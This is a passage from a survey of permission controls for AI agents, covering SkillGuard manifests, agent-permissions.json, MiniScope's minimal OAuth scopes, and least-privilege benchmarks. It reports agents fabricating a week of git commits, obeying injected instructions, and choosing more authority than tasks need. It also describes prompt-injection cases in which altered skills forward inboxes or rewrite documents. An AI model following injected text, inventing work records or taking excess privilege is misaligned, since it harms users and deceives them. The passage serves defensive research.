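SkillGuard cut the success rate of contextual attacks by about two fifths and of obvious ones by half. The choice of agent made a bigger difference. Claude Code without SkillGuard let through far fewer attacks than Gemini CLI with it, partly because Claude Code refused suspicious instructions or stopped to ask, and partly because it often failed to finish complicated tasks, including attacks. All three models tested are small. The team left out the largest models because of cost, so the results provide little evidence of how much a manifest would add to a stronger model's own caution.

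Only Codex completed fewer tasks with SkillGuard, finishing 32 of 41 compared with 40 without it. Pan and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is a fifth of the tasks Codex completed without SkillGuard. They suggest that the manifests omitted capabilities Codex needed for legitimate steps. That would fit with how hard it is to declare what a skill needs, since all three agents used the same manifest and only Codex took steps that the manifest didn't cover. These task figures come from runs with the contextual attacks present, and the team did not report how often SkillGuard interferes with an unaltered skill.

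SkillGuard increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by 24.7 per cent on average. Running time rose from 190 to 365 seconds per run for Codex, because it tended to plan again after a refusal, but fell from 338 to 193 seconds for Claude Code, because it tended to give up. In one case, the user wanted a summary of recent commits, but the folder had no git repository. An unprotected agent followed the injected instructions, created a repository, invented a week of commits and summarised them, which took 1,184 seconds. With SkillGuard, the agent reported after 80 seconds that the task was impossible.

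Pan and colleagues call their attack figures a lower bound on protection because the experiment approved every request for a declared capability, whereas a real user might refuse some. That holds only if the deployed system blocks undeclared capabilities outright, as the experiment did. If users decide about those too, some will approve requests that the experiment blocked, and protection could be worse than the figures in the table.

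### Why many attacks still succeed

SkillGuard failed to block 31 of the 53 contextual attacks that succeeded without it, and 27 of the 55 obvious ones. According to the team's error analysis, these attacks typically used permissions the skill had legitimately declared.

One altered email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding requires permission to post data and to call an external service. Sending the email the user asked for requires the same permissions, so the manifest had to declare both for the skill to work. Another altered skill told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a Word document. The agent read one file and wrote one file, as it would for any edit, and only the words it wrote were harmful.

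Pan and colleagues propose that manifests should also list the web domains a skill may contact. This would stop a skill that legitimately needs one service from sending data to an attacker's server. It would not stop the inbox from being forwarded, because those messages leave through the same email service as legitimate ones. A rule about recipients might catch them, and SkillGuard's format allows constraints on a call's arguments, but whoever writes the rule would have to know the right recipients before the user names them. No constraint on files or addresses would have protected the altered document, because SkillGuard checks tool calls and this attack changed only the content the model put in one.

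### When the website writes the manifest

Website owners may also want to decide what visiting agents do on their sites. A rail company, for example, might welcome agents that look up trains but object to ones that reserve hundreds of seats. At present, many sites that worry about automated visitors block all of them. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a file called `agent-permissions.json` in which a site's owner states which interactions are allowed. They call it a permission manifest, although the owner writes it for software that other people run.

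The file sits at a standard location on the site, and a page can link to a different version that applies there instead. It has four main fields:

- `metadata` gives the version of the format, the date of the last update and the author.
- `resource_rules` lists what agents may do with particular parts of a page.
- `action_guidelines` contains broader rules in plain language.
- `api` points to interfaces built for software, including MCP servers, which agents should use in preference to the web page where they can.

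Only the first two are mandatory. Part of the rail company's file could look like this:

```json
{
  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#seat-search",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 20, "window_seconds": 600 }
      }
    },
    {
      "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#pay",
      "allowed": true,
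      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
    }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {
      "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Reserve seats for resale."
    }
  ]
}
```

An agent may submit the seat search up to 20 times in ten minutes, and may press the payment button if a person confirms. The rules identify these parts of the page by selectors, the labels that web designers already use for styling, so the owner doesn't need to add markup. The software that drives the agent's browser can check the rules before each click and block any that they forbid, even if the model attempts it.

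No program can check the rule about resale in that way. The agent's developer can only add the rule to the model's input and hope the model follows it. Doing so also gives a hostile site another way to deliver a prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text.

### Comparison with robots.txt

The proposal is modeled on `robots.txt`, a plain text file that websites have used since 1994 to mark pages search engines should not crawl. It can allow or disallow addresses, and some crawlers also respect a requested delay between visits. Unlike `robots.txt`, the new file can permit an agent to read a page but forbid it to make a purchase there. It can also limit how often an agent acts and require human confirmation.

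Both files depend on voluntary compliance. Marro and colleagues observe that the big search engines have consistently obeyed `robots.txt`, while programs that collect as much text as possible often ignore it. Search engines and most sites generally want people to find the pages. The interests of shopping agents and shops are less well matched. A shop might forbid agents to read its prices to prevent comparison, but a user who asked for the cheapest kettle would prefer an agent that read them anyway. Marro and colleagues expect the file to suit sites that provide information or services better than sites that depend on advertising, since even an agent that follows the rules doesn't look at the advertisements.

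The scheme works only if developers of agents and browser-control software make their products check the file by default. Marro and colleagues argue that developers will do this to avoid being blocked, and that sites can then concentrate on blocking agents that break the rules. This assumes that a site can tell which agents are breaking them. A site can count how often a visitor submits a form, but it can't detect whether a person approved a payment, because the click looks the same either way. The rail company is therefore least able to check the rule that matters most to it.

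*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a rival file, `agents.txt`, which sorts visitors into classes such as personal agents, subscribers' agents and crawlers that gather training data. Each request would carry a label with the agent's purpose, and the site's server would apply the matching rule. The paper contrasts this with the honour system of `robots.txt`, which visitors can ignore. Enforcement by the server is a real gain, but a crawler could claim to be a personal agent unless something verifies the label. The example file requires a token as proof only from subscribers' agents. It also has a class for malicious bots, which are unlikely to identify themselves.

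There is little sign so far that anyone uses `agent-permissions.json`. Marro and colleagues describe two programs that their own group wrote. One generates the file for a site. The other, *agent permissions python*, helps agents follow it by finding and validating the file, checking planned clicks against the rules and turning the guidelines into text for the model. Marro and colleagues name no website that has published the file and no outside agent that reads it. A March 2026 copy of the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's *agent-permissions.json* project page called the standard "non-binding" and still a work in progress, and showed nine recorded changes.

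## Building a permission hierarchy and computing the smallest grant

The manifests described so far don't rank permissions, so when either of two would suffice for a job, they don't show which one allows less. Online services already publish the information needed to rank their permissions. Their documentation lists the operations that outside software can request, called API methods, and the OAuth scopes that authorize each one. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) uses these lists to arrange a service's scopes in a hierarchy, then computes the smallest set of scopes that covers an agent's plan. Nobody has to write a policy, and the computation doesn't use a language model.

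### From job roles to scopes

MiniScope builds on hierarchical role-based access control. In ordinary role-based access control, an administrator assigns permissions to roles instead of people. A hospital might define a "nurse" role with permission to read and update charts, and give it to every nurse. The hierarchical version also orders the roles, and a higher role inherits the permissions of those below it. The administrator can then place "ward manager" above "nurse" and add only the extra permissions, such as approving rosters.

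MiniScope builds its hierarchy by collecting the methods that each scope authorizes from a service's documentation. Scope A is below scope B if A's methods are a subset of B's. Scopes that authorize the same methods have the same position. If each of two scopes authorizes a method that the other doesn't, neither is below the other. Zhu and colleagues treat higher scopes as more sensitive because they support more methods and so give broader access.

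Anyone with the same documentation can repeat these steps and get the same hierarchy. This is an advantage over SkillGuard's protection levels, which its designers had to assign by judgement.

### What the Google Calendar hierarchy shows

Google Calendar has 17 scopes and 37 methods, and the scopes' names are a poor guide to which scopes include which others. `calendar.events.public.readonly` and `calendar.events.owned.readonly` each authorize every method that `calendar.events.readonly` does and more, although their longer names suggest they are narrower. By the same measure, `calendar.events.owned` includes `calendar.events`. Similarly, Outlook's `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't include `Mail.Read`, although the names suggest it does.

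Ordering scopes by the methods they authorize can also mislead. The scopes for public events and for events the user owns authorize the same methods, so they share one place in the hierarchy. A medical appointment would normally be among the user's own events rather than the public ones, so the user may care a great deal which scope an agent gets. Zhu and colleagues mention that the scopes apply to different resources, but still merge them. A scope higher in this hierarchy allows more kinds of operation, but it may reach less data.

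Most Calendar methods also have more than one possible scope. For example, either `calendar.readonly` or `calendar.calendars.readonly` authorizes `calendar.calendars.get`, which fetches a calendar's basic details. For 24 of the 37 methods, the scopes that work lie on more than one path through the hierarchy. When there are several paths, combining the narrowest scope for each planned call can miss a smaller grant in which one scope covers two calls.

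### The integer program

Zhu and colleagues therefore state the choice as an integer program, a problem of choosing whole numbers that minimize a sum while satisfying certain conditions. Each scope has a variable, x, which is 1 if the grant includes the scope and 0 if it doesn't.

```
minimize     the sum of cost(s) · x(s) over all scopes s

subject to   for every planned call, the sum of x(s) over the
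             scopes s that authorize the call is at least 1

             x(s) = 1 for every scope the user has already granted
             x(s) = 0 or 1 for every other scope
```

The covering condition ensures that each call in the plan is authorized by at least one granted scope. The weight of a scope is the number of methods it authorizes. A plan that involves several services splits into a separate problem for each service.

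Suppose an agent needs to make two calls, a and b, and the service offers three scopes. P authorizes a and c, Q authorizes b and d, and R authorizes a, b and e. P and Q cost 2 each and R costs 3. The narrowest scope for a is P and the narrowest for b is Q, so the shortcut gives this result:

| Grant | Methods allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q (narrowest scope for each call) | a, b, c, d | 2 + 2 = 4 |
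| R (the solver's answer) | a, b, e | 3 |

No smaller grant works, because P alone doesn't cover b and Q alone doesn't cover a. The solver's grant gives the agent one method it doesn't need, compared with two for the shortcut.

Earlier grants can change the solver's choice. If the user had already approved P for a task that needed only a, the program would keep P fixed. Adding Q would add 2 to the total and adding R would add 3, so the solver would add Q. The agent would then hold a, b, c and d, which is a larger grant than the solver chose when there were no earlier approvals. The permissions an agent holds therefore depend partly on the order of its tasks.

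The hierarchy is unnecessary for this calculation if the documentation lists every scope that authorizes each method, because the program can take its conditions and weights directly from that list. The hierarchy is more useful to a person who wants to see which scopes contain which.

### Problems with counting methods

Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another cost model, but they leave the search for a better one to later work. Their appendix contains the prompts for the experiments and the algorithm that builds the hierarchy, but no finer measure of cost. The simple count has two problems that they don't discuss, which the following invented examples illustrate.

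Adding up the costs of scopes counts any method they share more than once. Imagine a workspace service with these three scopes:

| Scope | Methods | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.readonly` | read note, list, search | 3 |
| `tasks.readonly` | read task, list, search | 3 |
| `workspace` | read note, read task, list, search, delete | 5 |

An agent has to read one note and one task. The two read-only scopes have a combined weight of 6, so the solver chooses `workspace`, which has a weight of 5. But the read-only scopes together allow only four methods, and `workspace` allows those four plus deletion. The solver has therefore returned a larger grant than the agent needs, regardless of how the risks are ranked.

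A better measure would be the footprint, the set of operations a grant allows, with each counted once. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) defines it this way and compares grants by whether one footprint contains another. The integer program could use this measure if each method had its own yes-or-no variable, which must be 1 if any chosen scope authorizes the method. The program would then minimize the number of authorized methods instead of the summed weights of the chosen scopes. In the workspace example, it would choose the read-only pair, which allows 4 methods.

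How often the fault occurs in real services is unknown. It can occur only when scopes share many methods and a broader scope adds just a few more. This combination is most likely in deep hierarchies such as Google's.

Counting methods also doesn't account for how much harm each one can do. Suppose an agent needs to open one email, and either of two scopes would allow it. The first authorizes thirty methods for reading mail. The second authorizes only two methods, one that opens a message and one that permanently deletes it. The solver selects the second because it authorizes fewer methods, although most people would rather grant the read-only scope.

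Weights could correct this, but someone would have to choose them. The ten applications in the MiniScope experiments have 933 methods, so a separate weight for each would give a reviewer 933 judgements to check. Three weights, for reading, changing and deleting, would be easier to defend, and a service's documentation usually makes clear which group a method belongs to. Even with three weights, the scheme would lose some of its appeal, because two administrators who chose different weights could get different answers from the same documentation.

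Some sufficient grants cannot be ranked, so changing the weights would not make every choice clear. Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the solver's answer is unique.

### From a plan to a checked call

Zhu and colleagues place MiniScope between the agent and the services it uses. In their example, a user asks an agent to reply to the latest email about an event next week and say that Friday suits them. The request passes through these steps:

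1. The agent draws up a plan in the form of a graph, in which each node is a tool call and each link shows that one call needs another's output. The first plan is to list the messages in Gmail and open the right one.
2. The solver sorts the calls by application, computes the cheapest scopes for each, and compares them with what the user has already granted. The agent starts with no permissions, so the user sees a request for read-only access to Gmail.
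3. If the user agrees, MiniScope records the grant and returns a session token to the agent. The token identifies the conversation and the grants that go with it. The user's real credentials stay in MiniScope's storage, out of the agent's reach.
4. The agent attaches the token to each call. A checker intercepts the call and looks up whether the session's grants authorize that method. If they do, it attaches the real credentials and forwards the call to Gmail. Otherwise the agent receives an error for insufficient permission.

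The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and to add this to the plan. The agent now plans to send one message and delete another. Its read-only grant covers neither action, so the solver computes a new set of scopes, and the user sees a request for full access to Gmail. In the example, the user refuses and the task ends.

The message is not lost, but the user's reply is not sent. The solver accepts the plan as input and cannot distinguish the call the user wanted from the one the attacker added, so it requests a scope that covers both. A user in a hurry who knows the agent must send something might well approve it.

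### What the security guarantee covers

Zhu and colleagues define security through a game between a challenger, who plays the user, and an adversary. The challenger chooses the services and sets which scopes authorize which methods. The adversary chooses the language model and the contents of every service, so both the model and the messages it reads may be malicious. The challenger then uses the agent for a number of rounds. Each round's record contains the user's prompt, the user's decision about permissions and the tool calls the services executed. MiniScope is secure if the permissions in force at each round authorize every call executed in that round.

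This guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model behaves, because ordinary code performs the check and the agent has no credentials to bypass it. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, which proposes a further layer of checks for high-risk agents, Zabolotnii (2026) calls this kind of enforcement "a genuine guarantee at the boundary it governs". He cautions, however, that each call may be permitted even though the evidence behind the task is out of date or has lost its source. For example, an agent could place a permitted order based on last month's stock figures.

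The definition doesn't require the grants to be small. A user who approved full access to every service on the first day would satisfy it, because every later call would be authorized. How small the grants are depends on the solver, which works from a plan that the untrusted model wrote. If the plan contains a needless deletion, the solver finds the smallest grant that allows the deletion along with the rest of the plan.

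The guarantee also assumes that the user's decisions are legitimate, and it covers only services whose tools do what their specifications describe. But a service with a wrong specification cannot put the others at risk. In the team's implementation, someone must also keep a table that links each tool on an MCP server to the API methods it uses, since the names often differ. If the table omitted a method that a tool calls internally, the checker would compare the grant with an incomplete list.

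The guarantee doesn't cover injected calls that stay within the user's grants, the kind of attack that also got past SkillGuard. For example, a Slack permission to send messages typically covers everyone in the workspace. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MiniScope could read the recipient from the plan and limit the grant to that person or channel. They deliberately kept the scheme coarse because they expect people who face very detailed requests to start approving them without reading them.

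### Ten applications and their hierarchies

The team reconstructed hierarchies for ten widely used applications. Height is the number of levels in a hierarchy. An application can have several separate trees, so the table gives both the tallest and the average:

| Application | Methods | Scopes | Greatest height | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 79 | 10 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Google Calendar | 37 | 17 | 5 | 5.0 |
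| Google Drive | 58 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Google Storage | 81 | 5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Slack | 247 | 84 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Dropbox | 120 | 13 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Outlook | 44 | 8 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Outlook Calendar | 51 | 7 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Notion | 32 | 7 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Zoom | 184 | 47 | 2 | 1.2 |

Google's designers defined some very broad scopes with narrower ones beneath them. Slack, Zoom and Dropbox have mostly separate, narrow scopes. Zhu and colleagues say all three of these hierarchies have a maximum height of 1, but their table gives 3 for Slack and 2 for Zoom.

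An average height near 1 means that most scopes stand alone. In Dropbox, each method belongs to exactly one scope, so a program can look up the scope for each call without any optimization. The solver is most useful for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. It would add little for an administrator who connects an agent only to services with flat catalogues, though the checker would still be useful.

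No public collection of real requests to such agents was available, so the team used a language model to generate requests. After removing duplicates, they had 949 requests that needed one method, 1,489 that needed several methods in one application, and 170 that involved several applications. The last group covered two suites, one with Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and the other with Slack, Gmail and Dropbox. The requests cover most methods in the single applications but only 15.1 per cent of the methods in the Slack suite.

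### Added running time

The team compared MiniScope with an agent that had no permission checks and with one that asked GPT-5 to work out the scopes. The average times in seconds were:

| Type of request | No checks | MiniScope | Scopes from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method, one application | 2.92 | 3.04 | 6.49 |
| Several methods, one application | 4.42 | 4.54 | 10.20 |
| Several methods and applications | 4.91 | 5.23 | 20.50 |

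The abstract gives the added time as 1–6 per cent, and the introduction as 1–7 per cent. The averages work out at about 4, 3 and 6.5 per cent. MiniScope added at most a third of a second, because a problem with a few dozen scopes is small for this kind of solver. Asking GPT-5 added 30 to 50 times as much delay as MiniScope. In the largest tasks, it also added about 50,000 tokens, or $0.063, per request.

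These times leave out the wait for the user to answer a permission request, which would usually be longer than the whole computation. (The team estimated how often users would have to answer in a separate simulation.)

### How language models did at the same problem

In the comparison of permissions, Zhu and colleagues gave five language models the plan and the full list of scopes for each method and asked for the minimum set of scopes. They counted an answer as infeasible if it didn't cover the plan, and as over-privileged if it covered the plan at a higher cost than the solver's answer.

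They report that the proprietary models found the optimal answer 70–83 per cent of the time, and the open ones 20–34 per cent. The proprietary models rarely left out a scope that the plan needed, except in the two Outlook applications. They did well on flat catalogues, sometimes matching the solver on every request, but in Google's deep hierarchies they could miss the solver's answer more than 40 per cent of the time, even for a single method.

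Requests that involved several applications were harder. The team attributes this to prompt length, but their figures suggest that the shape of the hierarchy matters more. The suite with Slack had 465 methods and the all-Google suite had 171, so the Slack prompts must have been much longer. Yet the lowest mismatch rate for any model was 33.8 per cent in the Slack suite and 79.6 per cent in the all-Google suite.

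The overprivilege ratio is the number of methods allowed by a model's answer divided by the number allowed by the solver's:

| Model | One method, one application | Several methods, one application | Several methods and applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.94 |
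| Qwen3 30B | 1.37 | 1.28 | 2.19 |

The range is 1.04 to 2.19 in the paper's text, though the lowest value in the table is 1.03. The solver's grants allowed about 30 methods on average, so a ratio of 1.04 means roughly one extra method and 2.19 means about 36 extra. GPT-5 often missed the solver's answer when requests involved several Google applications, but its errors seem to have been small.

Some of these errors may be answers that correctly follow the prompt. The prompt asks for the minimum scopes and tells the model to use a more specific scope wherever it can replace a broader one. It doesn't mention the cost that the solver minimizes. In the workspace example, a model that followed the prompt would choose the two read-only scopes. The experiment would record that answer as over-privileged because its cost is 6 and the solver's is 5, even though only the solver's answer allows deletion.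 The team didn't report how many mismatches were of this kind.

I expect a solver to do better than a language model here. Once the plan and the list of scopes are fixed, finding the smallest grant that covers the plan is a mathematical problem with an exact method, so there is little reason to give it to a language model. That matters more than the 2025 models' scores, and it applies to newer models too. Deciding which calls a task needs is a different problem, which MiniScope leaves to the agent's model.

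### AuthBench and later tests

Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested whether models can work out which permissions a task needs before carrying it out. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic terminal tasks. (An unrelated benchmark in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) has the same name.) The model receives the instruction and the environment, and must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs test whether an agent can finish the task under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

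Frontier models often wrote policies that left out files the task required and also granted access to files that were sensitive or that the task never used. Adjusting how much access the policies grant can't fix both mistakes, because granting more exposes more files and granting less breaks more tasks. More reasoning before the answer didn't solve the problem either. Each model failed more consistently in its own way, with some settling on policies that worked but exposed too much, and others on policies too restrictive for the task.

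Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two steps. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need, then checks whether the task supports each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8 per cent on models that tended to grant too little, and made attacks succeed less often on every model tested.

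MiniScope's solver wouldn't work on this test because it needs a finished plan and a published list of scopes, and a terminal task has neither. A shell command may read a configuration file that nobody mentioned. The comparison suggests that models in 2026 are still weak at predicting which files a task will touch, which is much harder than choosing from a list. When Xu gave six frontier models a list of grants, some minimal and some larger, they picked a minimal one in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1 per cent of decisions, though, they picked a grant that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

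Models also tend to plan with stronger tools than they need. *FORTIS* (2026) tested this on ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using skills with different levels of privilege and without telling the models to prefer the least powerful. Tu and Tu (2026) report in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* that *FORTIS* found substantial over-privilege, which grew when requests were incomplete or stressed convenience. MiniScope's solver would grant whatever scopes the chosen tools require, so if a plan used stronger tools than necessary, the grant would be minimal for that plan but still exceed what the task needs.

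Training can reduce a model's use of excess authority. Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks with a penalty for using more authority than the task required. On 500 other tasks, the share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent, and the share completed safely rose from 64.36 to 98.48 per cent. These figures are for the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the model from the best training run completed 97.63 per cent safely, and the models from the other two completed about 86 per cent safely. Tu and Tu recommend using such training in addition to permission checks and sandboxes, which they don't think it can replace.

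A simpler approach is to show the model how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried this on ToolPrivBench, a benchmark introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools that can all do the job, three of them far more powerful than necessary. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel form or by writing directly to the company database. The first call to each less powerful tool fails with a temporary error, so the agent has to choose between trying again and using a more powerful one.

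Parkinson and colleagues added a short privilege note to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". Across eight models, this cut premature use of the powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Notes of the same length about response times had no such effect. On most models, the privilege notes alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. The notes and an instruction to follow least privilege together raised the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool on seven of the eight models, in the best case from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent.

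Like MCP's tool annotations, these notes are only as reliable as whoever writes them. A hierarchy built from a service's own documentation could supply them, and the planner would then have the ranking before it chose its tools. But MiniScope's current costs would give a much higher number to the scope with thirty ways of reading mail than to the one that can delete it.

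## When two sufficient grants cannot be ranked

MiniScope's solver always returns a grant, but some tasks have no single smallest grant. In the example of the agent that needs to open one email, the read-only scope and the scope that can also delete a message each allow something the other doesn't, so deciding which is smaller requires a judgement about which risk matters more.

### Minimal grants and antichains

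Xu makes this precise by comparing the grants' footprints:

```
footprint(G)          all operations that at least one scope in G authorizes
G is sufficient       footprint(G) includes every operation in the task
G is smaller than H   footprint(H) includes all of footprint(G) and more
G is minimal          G is sufficient, and no sufficient grant is smaller
```

A task can have several minimal grants, which form an antichain, meaning that no grant's footprint contains another's. Every footprint covers the task, so the grants differ only in what else they allow, and choosing between them always changes what an attacker could do with the agent.

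Reading project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, is a task with two minimal grants:

| Scope | Methods | Methods that change something | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

It is surprising that a scope with "read-only" in its name allows 61 methods classed as changing something. Some of them may be harmless reads, because Xu inferred which methods change something from the type of web request and the method's name. An administrator worried that a hijacked agent will delete tables would choose the read-only scope, while one worried about leaks from the rest of the company's cloud would choose `bigquery`. MiniScope, which counts methods, would request `bigquery` without showing the alternative.

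The answer also depends on the exact task. According to Google Cloud's *Method* page for `projects.list`, the `bigquery.readonly` scope also authorizes listing projects. It is presumably narrower than `bigquery`, so an agent that needs only the list may have an easier choice. But Xu's Google tasks cover all the methods of a resource, so this task probably includes a call that `bigquery.readonly` doesn't authorize.

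Some grants that can't be ranked by footprint are still easy to choose between. Either `analytics.readonly` or `analytics.edit` lets an agent list Google Analytics accounts. The read-only scope authorizes 73 methods in three services, and the editing scope authorizes 148 in two. Most people would pick the read-only scope, even though it reaches one more service.

### How often the smallest grant doesn't exist

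To find out how common antichains are, Xu used the authorization tables that Google and Microsoft publish for developers. Google's tables cover 517 programming interfaces with 23,852 methods, and 46 per cent of the methods that need a scope accept more than one. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface that other software uses to reach Microsoft 365, and links 919 permissions to endpoints, the addresses at which Graph accepts particular operations. Microsoft treats applications acting on their own separately from those acting for a signed-in user, and work accounts separately from personal ones.

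The tables don't contain tasks, so Xu generated them. A Google resource task consists of all the methods for one resource, if between 2 and 25 of them need a scope. A Graph task consists of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts. A program then found every minimal grant for each task.

| Tasks | Number | Share without a unique minimum | Distinct antichains |
|---|---|---|---|
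| Graph, for a user's work account | 493 | 29.8% | 51 |
| Graph, application on its own | 450 | 30.7% | 45 |
| Graph, for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% | 3 |
| Google resources | 2,822 | 3.2% | 24 |

None of these tasks came from a deployed agent, so the shares describe the two catalogues rather than agents' daily work. Users whose agents mostly handle calendars and mail may face more or fewer of these choices. Tasks also often share an antichain, and the 147 work-account tasks without a unique minimum come from only 51 antichains. The result for personal accounts is based on eight tasks.

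The minimal grants for a task can differ widely in how many operations they allow. In the median antichain for work accounts, the widest grant allows 3.6 times as many operations as the narrowest, and in 27.5 per cent of these antichains it allows more than ten times as many. An agent can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel with a grant that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, one grant allows 248 operations and another allows 12,247. The larger Firebase grant counts as minimal because it lacks at least one operation that the smaller one allows.

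As that last example shows, the footprint test is so strict that a single unusual operation is enough to make two grants incomparable, even if nearly everyone would prefer the same one. Xu therefore also scored each grant on four measures of risk: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether the grant reaches any administrative functions. For 28.7 per cent of the incomparable Google pairs, two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders, as they do for BigQuery. The share was 23.4 per cent for Graph work accounts and 15.7 per cent for applications on their own.

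In the other pairs, which made up at least 70 per cent of each group, no two measures ranked the grants in opposite orders. The grants in almost every pair differed on at least one measure, so anyone who accepts the four measures can rank nearly all of these pairs. A modest amount of extra information would therefore settle many of the 29.8 to 33.3 per cent of Graph tasks that have no unique minimum.

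Granting permissions one step at a time rarely gives an agent more than its workflow needs, at least on Google's services. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows of two to eight methods, always choosing the narrowest minimal grant for the next step. The agent ended up with a minimal grant for the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5 per cent of them. Task order can affect an agent's permissions, as it can in MiniScope, but it rarely did in these simulations.

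### What a privilege level hides

A common way to rank permissions is to give each one a number. Microsoft assigns almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. These levels are easy to compare, and a program can refuse every permission above a chosen level. But with numbers, any two permissions must rank as higher, lower or equal, even when neither allows everything the other does.

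One of Xu's examples is the task of listing and creating OAuth permission grants, the records that let one application use another on a user's behalf. An application can do this with either `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Both permissions are at level 4, so an administrator who looked only at the level would see no difference.

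Microsoft's documentation for the command that creates such a grant lists the 11-endpoint permission as "least privileged" and the 355-endpoint one as higher privileged. Xu deliberately left these recommendations out of the analysis, which compares only what permissions allow.

However, the endpoint count includes only the operations that a grant allows directly, not those that its holder could obtain by using it. According to the entry for *DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All* in an independent catalogue of Graph permissions, an app with this permission can manage delegated permissions for any API. An attacker with access to those 11 endpoints might therefore be able to give another application access to a user's mail. Level 4 may be a fair rating for both permissions, and the one with the larger footprint may not be the more dangerous.

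Across all pairs of incomparable minimal grants, Microsoft's levels were equal for 67.4 per cent of work-account pairs and 74.4 per cent of application pairs. But the scale is coarse, and levels were also equal for about 61 per cent of pairs in which one footprint contained the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair only once, the rates for the two kinds of pair were nearly the same. Equal levels are arguably right for grants that can't be ranked, but they don't show whether two grants are much alike or carry quite different risks.

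### Privilege levels in two benchmarks

Levels also determine what counts as a mistake in tests of AI agents. *FORTIS* has 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and files. Its designers placed each one on a five-step ladder:

| Level | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | Observe, such as counting unread messages |
| 1 | Read content |
| 2 | Modify, with changes that can be undone |
| 3 | Execute a single action that can't be undone |
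| 4 | Act in bulk or as an administrator |

In the first part of the benchmark, a model reads a request and short descriptions of 20 skills, without their levels, and picks one. By design, each request has exactly one correct answer, the skill at the lowest sufficient level. Both `email-observe` (level 0) and `email-manage` (level 4) can handle a request to check unread counts, but only `email-observe` is correct. In the second part, the model receives a skill's full instructions and every tool in the domain, and chooses the tools to call.

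Failure rates in the first part ran from 35.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7 per cent for GPT-5.4. Models failed on 3.3 to 16.7 per cent of cases when the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, and on 75.3 to 87.3 per cent when it hinted at a wider scope than the task needed. Since the prompt didn't mention least privilege, these figures measure the models' default behaviour rather than their ability to follow a rule.

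The second part is harder to interpret. Models failed on 45.2 to 66.6 per cent of 1,543 requests, but the scoring counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privilege, even a harmless one at level 0. It also counts an empty or unreadable answer as a failure. In the shopping domain, none of the ten models matched the reference set more than 2.2 per cent of the time. Such uniformly low scores may be partly due to flaws in the reference answers.

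Validating the benchmark exposed the problem of incomparable grants. Two authors checked 200 answers and disagreed on seven, mostly about whether one broad tool or several narrow ones made up the true minimum. They discussed each case and agreed on one answer. That is a sensible way to build a test, but a real catalogue still contains the difficult cases.

ToolPrivBench depends less on there being a single least-privileged choice, because a model may use any of the three ordinary tools in a scenario. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* reports that two language models first checked that every tool could do the job, and human reviewers then discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous. The remaining scenarios measure restraint where one group of tools clearly has more privilege.

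Six of the eleven models tested used a powerful tool too early in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Failures of the ordinary tools caused much of this early use. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It made one small model slightly more restrained and another less restrained, although both became much better at refusing.

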